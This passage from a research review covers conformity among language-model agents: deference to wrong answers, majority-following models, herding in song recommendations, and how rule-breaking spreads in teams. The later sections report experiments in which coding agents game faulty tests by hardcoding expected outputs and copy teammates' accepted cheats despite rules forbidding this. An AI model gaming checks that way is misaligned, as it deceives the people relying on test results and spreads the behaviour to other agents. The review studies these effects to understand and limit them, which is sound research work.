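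The same experiment also makes it harder to separate inference from deference. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched those from the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend on only some of the same weights.

### Newer models and models that reason

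Hu and Qu tested small models that had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning, and left larger commercial systems to future work. Tests on newer models have varied the source of a wrong answer but have not included a bare assertion.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, added one sentence to exam questions in English and four Indian languages, such as "A subject expert chose option B". Each question had the same wrong option in every version, and the models answered without extended reasoning. The table shows how often they switched to that option after answering correctly without the sentence:

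| Model | Another AI | Student | Majority | Expert | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 12.9% | 37.0% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 17.0% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 66.0% | 1.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 34.7% | 20.4% | 37.0% | 27.3% | 25.9% |

If a model copied an answer regardless of its source, the effect would be equally strong in every column. Such copying could explain only a few of Claude Sonnet 4.6's switches, because the model switched just 1.3% of the time when the named source was another AI. However, a distrusted label might also push a model away from the option and hide some copying. Qwen3-32B followed a source that was right 20% of the time as readily as one that was right 90% of the time, but even this model responded to the word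 "expert".

Models with low rates in some columns might still often repeat an answer that has no speaker attached. A bare "The answer is B" may sound more authoritative than a report that a student guessed B, and in Hu and Qu's small models, one bare line was far more effective than one named speaker.

Shapira and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. These models also followed a wrong claim more often when they were told its source had a better record. They followed apparently credible sources most often, then a user's unsupported claim, then an acquaintance's. Telling the models that only a private grader, and not the user, would see their answer made little difference, which counts against deference as the cause. When the suggestions were a mixture of right and wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's and 27% of those from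 credible sources, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Some evidence suggests that the speaker matters more for reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave twelve open models hints about which option to choose, and they moved to the suggested option in 20.2% to 44.6% of cases on average. Hints that appealed to sycophancy moved them more than hints in metadata or grading information, which have no speaker. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) similarly found that an expert's suggestion influenced three small models more than a tag marking an option as correct. Neither comparison keeps the wording fixed, so the form of the hints, rather than the speaker, could explain the results.

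A hint also seems to influence a reasoning model throughout its reasoning, rather than only when it answers. *Thought Branches* (2025) took reasoning that models had written after reading a hint, cut it off at different sentences and let the models continue without the hint. The more of the original reasoning was kept, the more often they reached the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The models also wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often when they had seen a hint. The hint had influenced many small steps, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider, so the final answer could follow from the model's own reasoning rather than being copied from the hint.

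## From individual responses to group consensus

In a group of agents, unlike in a scripted-peer test, each answer becomes part of what the others read next. A small lead for one option may then fade, or it may grow until the whole group agrees, depending on how strongly each agent responds to the lead it sees.

### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured this response in groups that had to choose between two meaningless options, usually the letters k and z. The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Each group starts evenly split. The software picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, described as "friends", each with a random name and its current letter. The agent has no memory and does not see its own earlier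 choice. It replies with the opinion it wants to support, and the software updates the list and picks another agent.

If N₊ of the N agents support the first option and N₋ support the second, the first option's lead is:

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N

A 60:40 split is a lead of 0.2, and a unanimous group has a lead of 1 or −1. The probability that an agent chooses the first option approximately follows this rule:

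P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force β measures how strongly an agent's choice follows the current majority. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a very high β it always joins the majority.

Suppose that 100 agents are split 60:40. With a majority force of 2, each agent chooses the leading option with a probability of about 69%. With a force of 0.8, the probability is about 58%, which is less than the option's current share. If all 100 agents chose again at the same time, and then repeated this, the number supporting the leading option would on average develop roughly as follows:

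| How agents choose | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority force of 2 | 60 | 69 | 82 | 93 | 97 |
| Majority force of 0.8 | 60 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 54 |
| Each copies one peer at random | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

When the lead m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so each round multiplies the lead by about β. A small lead therefore grows only if the force β is above 1. In the experiment, agents choose one at a time, which changes how fast the lead grows or shrinks but not which of the two happens.

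The last row of the table shows that following others does not always produce a consensus. An agent that copies a random peer picks the leading option with a probability equal to that option's share of the group, so the lead stays the same on average, as beliefs do in Choi and colleagues' model of debate. A lead grows reliably only if agents pick the majority option with a probability greater than its share.

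### From a majority to unanimity

A force above 1 produces a lasting majority but not necessarily a unanimous group. With a force of 2, the lead stops growing at about 0.96, where 2.1% of agents choose the minority option at any moment. That is about one agent in a group of 50, and the group becomes unanimous as soon as this agent happens to rejoin the majority. In a group of 1,000, about 21 agents would have to rejoin at the same time.

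For larger forces, the share of dissenters is about e^(−2β), so their expected number is Ne^(−2β). This falls to one when:

β = ½ ln N

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations in the lead. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, the time to reach unanimity grows only logarithmically with group size, while below it the time grows exponentially, so a large group will practically never become unanimous.

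In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B could readily become unanimous in groups of up to about 30 agents, GPT-4o in groups of up to about 80, and GPT-4 Turbo in groups of up to about 1,000. At 1,000 agents, the largest size tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for readily becoming unanimous. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't show what current models can do.

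The sizes are also easy to misread, because they are limits on complete agreement. A group of 1,000 agents with a force of 2 would fail the test even though 98% of its members agreed. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents broke up step by step into small, stable groups. The software made these splits, not the agents, by dividing any group that was not unanimous after each agent had chosen about ten times.

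In most of these models, the majority force weakened as the group grew, which is why the larger groups failed. A later study by some of the same researchers, described below, found that the majority force in three newer models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini) stayed about the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. The size limits may therefore have been a weakness of older models.

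The preprint reports some exceptions to De Marzo's statement in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) that every model followed the same mathematical law. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the curve and tended to choose against small majorities. Two of the five prompt wordings gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve, and one wording had a milder effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The majority force therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

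A model with a weak majority force may still be able to identify the majority. When the prompt asked for the most frequent letter in a sequence, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly in 95% of cases with 51 letters and 80% of cases with 501 letters that were almost evenly divided. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that the original prompt's results come from its social nature. But the original prompt also gives a different instruction. It asks which opinion the agent wants to support, which does not require the agent to choose the most common one. A better control would show the agent the same letters without any names and ask it to choose one.

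### Groups that settle on the option they like less

A choice between k and z gives agents no reason to prefer either option. In real work, one option is often better, but a group may still keep the worse one. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* gives the example of programming agents that repeatedly choose an inefficient function because it is already common in their shared code.

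De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added such preferences to the experiment. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels" to "cats" against "dogs". The rule now has a second number, h, for the agents' bias toward the first option:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The bias h has the same effect as adding h to the first option's lead. If h is 0.1, an agent that sees an even split chooses as an unbiased agent would if the first option led by 0.1.

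Groups that started evenly split settled on the opinion their members favoured, and groups settled on the other only when the experimenters gave it a large enough majority at the start. Evenly split groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents, given the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", always settled on the first. When 70% of the agents started with the second, some groups settled on the first and some on the second. When 90% did, virtually all groups stayed with the second. Groups using the same model always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", even from a very unfavourable start. The researchers created the false majorities in these experiments, although Dolan writes that early interactions did.

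Both kinds of result follow from the rule. Suppose the majority force is 2 and the bias is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split then chooses the favoured option 60% of the time. If more than about 40% of the group starts with the favoured option, its support grows. If less of the group does, its support shrinks until only 3% or 4% of agents choose it, and a large group stays there for a very long time. If the bias is 0.3 instead, an agent that sees an even split chooses the favoured option 77% of the time, and the group moves to that option from any starting split.

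The boundary between these two cases is:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. With a force of 2, h_c is 0.27, and with a force of 3 it is 0.43, so agents that follow the majority more closely need a stronger bias to escape it. The share of opinion pairs below the boundary was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 random pairs per model, starting groups with 95% of the agents on the less favoured side. The boundary correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed on that side from those on which they moved to the favoured side.

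A temporary influence can have the same effect as an unfavourable start. The researchers added "stubborn" agents, which never changed their opinion, to groups of 50 Gemma agents and later removed them. Thirty-five stubborn agents were enough to move a group permanently to "biological sex classification". With renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. In the example with a force of 2 and a bias of 0.1, the paper's equations imply that about 15 stubborn agents would tip a group of 50. According to the paper, some cases need fewer than 10% as many stubborn agents as ordinary ones. The remaining agents don't remember the stubborn ones, but the list of opinions still reflects their influence.

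The word "misalignment" in the title is stronger than the experiment supports. It means only that a group holds the opinion opposite to the one it would reach from an even start. In many of the pairs neither opinion is wrong or dangerous, and some pairs are about pizza or coffee. The researchers also estimated the bias, h, from prompts that listed other agents' opinions, so it does not measure how a model answers when asked alone. The agents had little chance to resist, because they could not see their own earlier opinions, received no arguments, and ran with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum where the model had such a setting.

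The result does show that testing a single agent can miss how a group will behave. An agent responds to the majority it sees, but its peers may choose differently on their own. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* measured this gap in groups where 80% of the agents privately dissented. After a discussion, agents underestimated the share of dissenters by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. The prompt gave agents the goal of fitting in, but this explains only part of their conformity. Removing the goal lowered conformity by an average of 14 points across eight models, and removing a statement that the others seemed supportive lowered it by 3 points.

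### Conventions, thresholds and committed minorities

Groups can also reach a consensus when no agent sees the whole group. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used a naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes its last five games but doesn't mention a wider population.

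The experiments used groups of 24 agents running on four models that are now old: three from the Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' letters rarely matched at first, but one letter quickly replaced the others. Groups running on every model except the oldest, Llama 2 70B, reached a shared convention by the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached one.

Some letters became the convention much more often than others. When the list contained the whole alphabet, this reflected the agents' own preferences, and groups settled on "A". With the ten-letter list, groups of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still favoured certain letters, even though individual agents showed no significant preference in their first game. Ashery and colleagues suggest that the preference arises during play, as agents respond to different histories of successes and failures, so testing an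 agent without a history would not have revealed it.

The naming game rewards agents for matching their partners. A partner's past choices help predict what the next partner will choose, so an agent trying to score points has good reason to follow them. Consensus is therefore expected if agents treat others' choices as evidence, and it is weak evidence about whether they would follow their peers without a reward. The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' study had no such incentive.

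Ashery and colleagues also added a committed minority of agents that always chose a new letter, and found that such a minority can impose its choice on the larger population. In theoretical models, a minority needs to make up between 10% and 40% of the group to overturn a convention, and in experiments with people about 25% was enough. These figures do not necessarily apply to language models. In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues' experiment, the number of stubborn agents needed varied greatly with the model and the opinions. Baronchelli makes a similar point about a later naming-game study, in a report by City St George's, the London university where he works. He says no single group size marks a change in behaviour, because that size depends on the model and the decision.

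A group's tipping point is different from an individual agent's threshold. In research on social contagion, an adoption threshold is the smallest share of others who must adopt a product or behaviour before an individual does. Two papers apply research on human peer influence to language models. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) studies how the models' opinions change under peer pressure, and *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) compares their thresholds with people's. In the second paper's choice experiments, the models were more susceptible to social influence than the human subjects, which implies lower thresholds.

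The tanh rule can also describe a threshold. With a very high majority force, an agent almost always chooses the first option when m is above −h and almost never when it is below. The bias sets where the threshold is, and the majority force sets how sharp it is. With a bias of 0.1, agents switch to the option they like less once it has more than 55% of the group.

### Song recommendations with visible counts

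Hashemi and colleagues studied a more complex choice, in which agents had some basis for their own judgment. Their experiment follows the Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and, in some conditions, saw how often others had downloaded each one. They used 48 newly generated songs, presented as text. A prompt gave each agent an age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. The agent chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song.

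Each of 13 models ran in 17 separate populations, or "worlds":

| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What agents see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, without counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with the number of recommendations so far |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles ordered by number of recommendations, with the counts |

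The experiment had 168,480 agents. The independent world shows how popular each song is when agents can't see earlier choices, and the parallel worlds show whether the same songs become the most popular each time.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the recommendations in an influence world departed from independent judgment with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over songs of p ln(p / p₀)

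Here p is a song's share of all recommendations in the influence world, and p₀ is its share in the independent world. If every song has the same share in both worlds, D is 0. If two songs have equal shares in the independent world and split 80:20 in the influence world, D is 0.19.

Visible counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as humans did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Models without reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Individual models varied widely. Under strong influence, GPT-5 was close to the human figure, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

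Showing agents the counts also made the worlds less predictable. Different songs became the most popular in different worlds, whereas two random halves of the same population gave each song nearly the same share when agents saw no counts. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity in the independent world did, in every model under strong influence and in 12 of 13 under weak influence.

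The design gives early recommendations a lasting advantage. Agents can recommend only the songs they have selected, and they select four of 48 from the titles alone. They may therefore never read a good song that has no recommendations. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents select 12 songs, divergence and unpredictability fell, although the main patterns remained.

In the human data, later choices partly corrected the early ones. Hashemi and colleagues correlated songs' popularity in the first and second halves of each influence world with their popularity in the independent world. Among people, the correlation rose between halves from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence, with increases in 15 of the 16 worlds. Among the models, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was near zero. A longer run might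 still have corrected the models' choices.

The comparison with people is only approximate. People heard real songs and decided whether to download them, while the agents read lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. The models may also recognise the design, as they may recognise Asch's. The comparison between models is stronger because they all received the same songs and prompts. Hashemi and colleagues call the results "runaway cascades", but "herding" is a better description than "information cascades" because the experiment does not show that agents had good reason to ignore their own judgment.

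### Why stronger models can follow more and herd less

The two lines of research have produced conflicting results about what happens as models improve. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, models with higher scores on the MMLU exam questions could reach unanimity in larger groups. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, models with higher scores on a general index of ability diverged less from independent judgment. The correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance.

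The tasks may explain the difference. In a choice between k and z, only the list of other agents distinguishes the options, so a model that uses its prompt well has no reason to resist the majority. In the song experiment, the prompt also contains lyrics and a description of the agent's tastes, and a better model may give these more weight. Greater ability could therefore make an agent more responsive to the majority when it has no other information, but more resistant when it has a reason to prefer something else.

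The misalignment study only partly supports this. Within each of three model families, the larger model usually had a higher majority force than the smaller one, but the difference was large only in Qwen2.5. The larger models' biases were slightly stronger in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 but much weaker in Qwen2.5. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues warn that more capable models may become trapped more often. But their models answered with little or no reasoning, whereas Hashemi and colleagues let reasoning models reason before choosing.

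In the song experiment, the reasoning models herded less, but they also tended to have the highest ability scores, so the results do not show whether reasoning itself reduced herding. Testing the same model with reasoning on and off would separate the two effects. Even the models that herded less did not reliably correct early mistakes.

### Why the curve does not reveal its cause

The tanh rule can be rewritten in terms of log-odds, which makes it easier to compare with the three explanations:

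ln(P / (1 − P)) = 2βm

The log-odds of choosing an option are proportional to its lead. Any influence with this effect produces the same curve, whatever its cause.

An agent that infers from others can produce it by treating each peer's choice as an independent vote. In a group of N, the difference in votes is mN, so Bayes' rule gives log-odds of mN × ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is again each peer's accuracy. An agent that then chooses each option as often as it believes it to be right has a majority force of:

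β = (N / 2) × ln(q / (1 − q))

In a group of 50, a force of 2 corresponds to peers that are right 52% of the time. Neither k nor z is true, but an agent may still infer which letter is useful or expected.

Sycophantic deference produces the same curve if each peer the agent would please by choosing an option draws it toward that option, and each peer it would disappoint pushes it away. The share of peers pleased minus the share disappointed is again the lead. In-context copying can also produce the curve, because an attention head takes a weighted average of the text it reads. If the head gives every line of the list similar weight, its pull toward a letter depends on that letter's share of the list. If the model turns this pull into log-odds and the pull is strong enough, the model chooses the majority's letter with a probability higher than the majority's share, whereas an agent that copies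 one random peer chooses it with a probability equal to that share.

Much of the variation that smooths the curve probably comes from the prompts, which differ each time in their random names and the order of the list. A model could have a fairly sharp threshold for each prompt, but if that threshold shifted slightly between prompts, the average would still be a smooth S-shaped curve. If the smoothness came from randomness in how the model picks its words, raising the temperature setting from 0.2 to 1.0 should make the majority force about five times weaker, but De Marzo and colleagues found no substantial difference.

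The effect of group size is evidence against one version of inference, in which agents treat every peer as an independent source of fixed quality. Under that version, a 60:40 split among 500 peers would be much stronger evidence than the same split among 50, and the majority force would be ten times as high. Instead, the majority force fell with group size in most of the older models and changed little in the newer ones. Agents could still be making inferences if they expect their peers to share the same errors, because they would then respond mainly to the split and not to the number of peers. Deference and copying can also depend only on the split.

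Changing how the prompt introduces the peers has not separated the explanations either. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues described the peers as fellow AI assistants, survey respondents or participants in a discussion, and the curve kept its shape in all three models tested. Every version still presented a list of named agents with their opinions. The earlier tests of copying, inference and deference could separate the explanations. An experimenter would measure the majority force after removing the names, after stating that all the peers had copied one source, and after promising that no peer would see the agent's choice.

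## How rule-breaking spreads between agents

In the group experiments so far, agents copied each other's choice of a letter, an opinion or a song, and their instructions didn't forbid it. A deviation is behaviour that breaks the rules an agent was given or departs from its assigned goals. Most experiments on how deviations spread use reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. Suppose a code test expects the result 7 where the correct result is 8, and the instructions forbid tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent can submit correct code that fails or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent adds a line that returns 7 for that input. The cheating agent's teammates then see the line when they open a shared file.

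### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations of conformity make different predictions about what the teammates will do:

| What changes | Inference from others | Sycophantic deference | In-context copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record labels the cheat "accepted" instead of "rejected" | More imitation, because the label is evidence of what is allowed | More imitation, because the group or the grader approves | No change, because the code is the same |
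| The prompt names a teammate as the source | More imitation if the teammate seems to know the rules | More imitation | No change |
| Others will see what the agent does | No change | More imitation | No change |
| An honest agent posts a warning | Less imitation, but a smaller drop if the cheat was accepted | Less imitation, and more if the cheater posts an endorsement | Little change, because the cheat is still in the prompt |
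| Somebody deletes the record | Less imitation, unless notes preserve the conclusion | Less imitation, because no approval is visible | No imitation once the text is gone |
| The agent gets a new task and an empty record | Cheating continues if the agent remembers concluding that it is allowed | Cheating falls, because no teammate has cheated on this task | Cheating continues only while the old cheat is in the conversation |

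An agent that sees a teammate cheat can infer both that the trick works and that it is allowed. The label mainly affects the second inference, because an agent that can run the tests itself can find out without a label whether the trick works.

Deleting the record is a weaker test of these explanations than it seems. A language model has only its prompt and the files it can read, so deletion removes the evidence, the approval and the text together. The explanations predict different results only if something else survives, such as a note that "the team accepts this".

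### When one deviation causes more than one

Let q₀ be the probability that an agent deviates when it has seen no deviation, and q₁ the probability when it has seen one. If n agents read about each deviation, it causes on average this many more:

R = n(q₁ − q₀)

Deviation grows from a small start if R is above 1. The formula subtracts q₀ because some readers would have deviated anyway.

Peer influence also increases deviation below this threshold. Suppose that q₀ is 1%, q₁ is 21% and each deviation has four readers, so R is 0.8. One deviation causes 0.8 more, those cause 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, counting the first. About 5% of the group will then deviate, compared with 1% if each member acted alone.

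Several papers from 2026 use a condition for when an idea or behaviour spreads between agents. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Mind Viruses* that an idea tends to spread if each agent that adopts it meets more than 1/p others, where p is the probability of passing it on. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) borrow the reproduction number from epidemiology. They define it as the number of agents a deviating agent reaches before it stops, times the probability that each one adopts the behaviour. Correcting or isolating the deviating agent sooner reduces the number it reaches, and more resistant recipients are less likely to adopt the behaviour.

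A third version takes into account which work gets passed on. In Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, each agent reads k earlier submissions, all of which passed the automated check. The condition for growth is:

kθ₁ / u₀ > 1

Here θ₁ is the probability that an agent cheats when exactly one of its k examples is a cheat, and u₀ is the probability that it passes honestly when none of them is a cheat. The formula assumes that nobody cheats without an example. With five examples and a θ₁ of 4%, the left side is 0.25 if agents solve 80% of tasks honestly and 2 if they solve 10%. Cheating can therefore spread on hard tasks even when agents rarely copy it, because few honest solutions pass the check and reach the next agent.

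### Seventeen experiments with faulty tests

The largest set of experiments on how rule-breaking spreads between agents is in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a November 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Vaid, the sole author, owns equity in a start-up that builds multi-agent simulations of companies. Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and 16,129 of these ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

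The agents worked on programming problems whose visible tests included a wrong expected value, so every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited modifying or bypassing tests and writing code for particular test inputs. Agents that could not complete the task were supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. Agents could run the tests before submitting. In the team conditions, they could also open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which usually labelled code that passed the visible tests "accepted" and other code "rejected".

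Seven percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team members cheated when they had an empty record and did not receive the sentence. The instructions, rather than team membership, therefore account for most of this early cheating.

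In later rounds, 94% of agents cheated if they had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. This gap exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The agents themselves filled these records, so a record with only honest work came from a team in which nobody had cheated, perhaps because its problem was harder to cheat on. Vaid avoided this difficulty in another experiment by planting the cheats:

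| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats | Readers needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 3 |

The last column applies the growth condition to the first two columns. For Terra, one cheat raises the probability of cheating by 41 points, so R is 0.82 with two readers and 1.23 with three. For Luna, one cheat raises it by 52 points. That is far less than the 90-point gap between 4% and 94%, but still enough for cheating to grow in a team of three.

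Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, as did two small open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat, so imitation would stop at any agent running on it.

### Permission or a method that works

Vaid offers two explanations for the imitation. The agent may take the "accepted" label as permission, or it may learn from the teammate's code how to pass a test that every correct solution fails. Both explanations are consistent with the agent inferring from others what is allowed or what is useful. But the agent could also be deferring to what it sees as approval, or copying the method.

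To test the permission account, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and varied its label in the record. The odds of imitation were 22 times as high when the cheat was labelled accepted as when it was labelled rejected, had no label, or came with a notice that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Adding that notice alone cut imitation from 96% to 68%. Agents also read in the notice that the teammate had been penalised, so the penalty, rather than the reversal, may have caused part of the drop. Either way, imitation should not have changed if agents were only copying the code, because the code was the same.

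Edits to the accepted record had mixed effects. A heading that called the record "for information only" barely changed how often GPT-4.1 cheated, which was 80% of cases with the heading and 86% without it. A note that the visible test was known to be faulty lowered the rate more, from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, from 61% to 32% in Terra, and from 95% to 81% in Luna. The method still worked after the note was added, so the supplied-method account alone cannot explain the decrease.

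But many agents cheated without any sign of acceptance. The results for Luna can be lined up from different experiments:

| What the agent sees | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, and no sentence about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| The sentence about acceptance, but no cheat | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no sentence about acceptance | 54 of 84 (64%) |
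| A teammate's cheat, with the label and the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The comparison is rough because the experiments did not all use the same problems, but it suggests that either seeing a method or being told that somebody accepted the cheating is enough for many agents. The sentence raises cheating by 38 points without showing a method, and the unlabelled cheat raises it by 58 points without stating that anybody accepted it. Much of the effect remains without the label, just as some of the effect in quiz questions remains without a speaker. Agents may still infer permission from an unlabelled cheat, though, because the teammate who broke the rule is still on the team.

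An AI reviewer did not reliably prevent cheating from spreading. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Another agent then saw each cheat in the record, along with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) cheated too. Interpreting that rate requires a comparison with similar agents that saw no cheat, because Luna's cheating rate with an empty record ranged from 0% to 44% across experiments.

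Verbatim copying cannot explain these results, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code. The agents could still have copied more loosely, since a model can also reproduce the meaning of a text in new words.

Vaid also looked for signs of permission in Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations, using a probe (a simple classifier) trained to detect a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for being told that cheating was allowed, the model scored 0.49 after a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that the label registered as permission.

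### Whose cheat it is and who objects

In the first experiment, showing single agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Describing the snippet as a teammate's accepted submission did not change that rate, as in-context copying predicts. But the description also mentioned acceptance, which had a strong effect in the later experiments. Perhaps the snippet was unconvincing, because agents were also much less likely to imitate cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84) than cheats written by other agents (48 of 84).

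A later experiment did find a difference between sources. All 84 agents imitated a teammate's accepted cheat, while 72 of 84 imitated the same cheat when the prompt presented it as their own earlier attempt. The copying explanation does not predict such a difference, but the other two are consistent with one.

Messages in the team chat provide a better test of deference. With an unlabelled cheat in the record, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When the cheater also posted a message endorsing its approach, 53 did. If agents wanted to agree with their teammates, the message should have made more of them cheat, and there was room for the rate to rise. The message should matter little to an agent that draws inferences, because the cheater had already shown its opinion of cheating by doing it.

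A warning from an honest agent, which named the faulty test and the rule, lowered the count to 18 of 84. In another experiment, one of six teammates cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Copying explains this drop poorly, because the cheat was still there to copy. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat. This difference is consistent with agents weighing the warning and the acceptance as conflicting evidence about what is allowed.

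The position of the objection may also have mattered. When an honest teammate's note about aborting the task appeared above that teammate's code in the record, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note. The record also contained an accepted cheat, so this result does not show whether the note's position or the accepted cheat weakened its effect.

When a prompt described a relationship worth protecting, agents' public answers differed from their private ones. The 17 experiments did not test whether reward hacking shows the same gap, because none of them varied whether others would see what an agent submitted. Agents can cheat even without teammates to please. Of the 68 single agents that received only the sentence about acceptance, 30 cheated, though they could still have been deferring to whoever ran the check.

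### New problems and new agents

Vaid next gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When this problem came in the same conversation as the first, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty.

Permission explains this well, because an agent that has learned that the system accepts cheats can apply that lesson to any problem. Copying could also explain it, since the old cheat was still in the conversation. So could consistency with the agent's own conduct, because most of the agents that saw the accepted cheat had presumably just cheated themselves, and their own code was in the conversation too.

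The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Of these new agents, 39% cheated, compared with 32% in the group whose first agent had seen an empty record. With 168 agents in each group, a gap of 7 points could be chance. The notes could have told the new agent that the system accepts cheats, but apparently they rarely did so in a way that changed its behavior. This is the closest test so far of deleting the record, and it suggests that the effect depends on text still in the prompt. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record before others read it would stop the imitation.

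Records that persist by design may be harder to clear. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. An agent passed on an idea in 55% of its next meetings if it had saved the idea in the file that the software loads into its system prompt. The rate was 17% if the idea was in another file, mostly because the agent never brought it up. By the 1/p condition, two meetings per agent would be enough for growth in the first case, and six in the second.

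### Cheating in a network of 256 agents

Vaid tested whether a single cheat can spread through a large group by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network contained one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 live agents. Each live agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for those without one.

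The planted cheater can explain only a small part of the first figure. The 11% is of the 764 live agents in four networks, so about 84 cheated. The four planted cheaters have at most 24 neighbours between them, so at least 60 agents cheated without a planted cheater next to them. That is at least 8% of the agents in that position.

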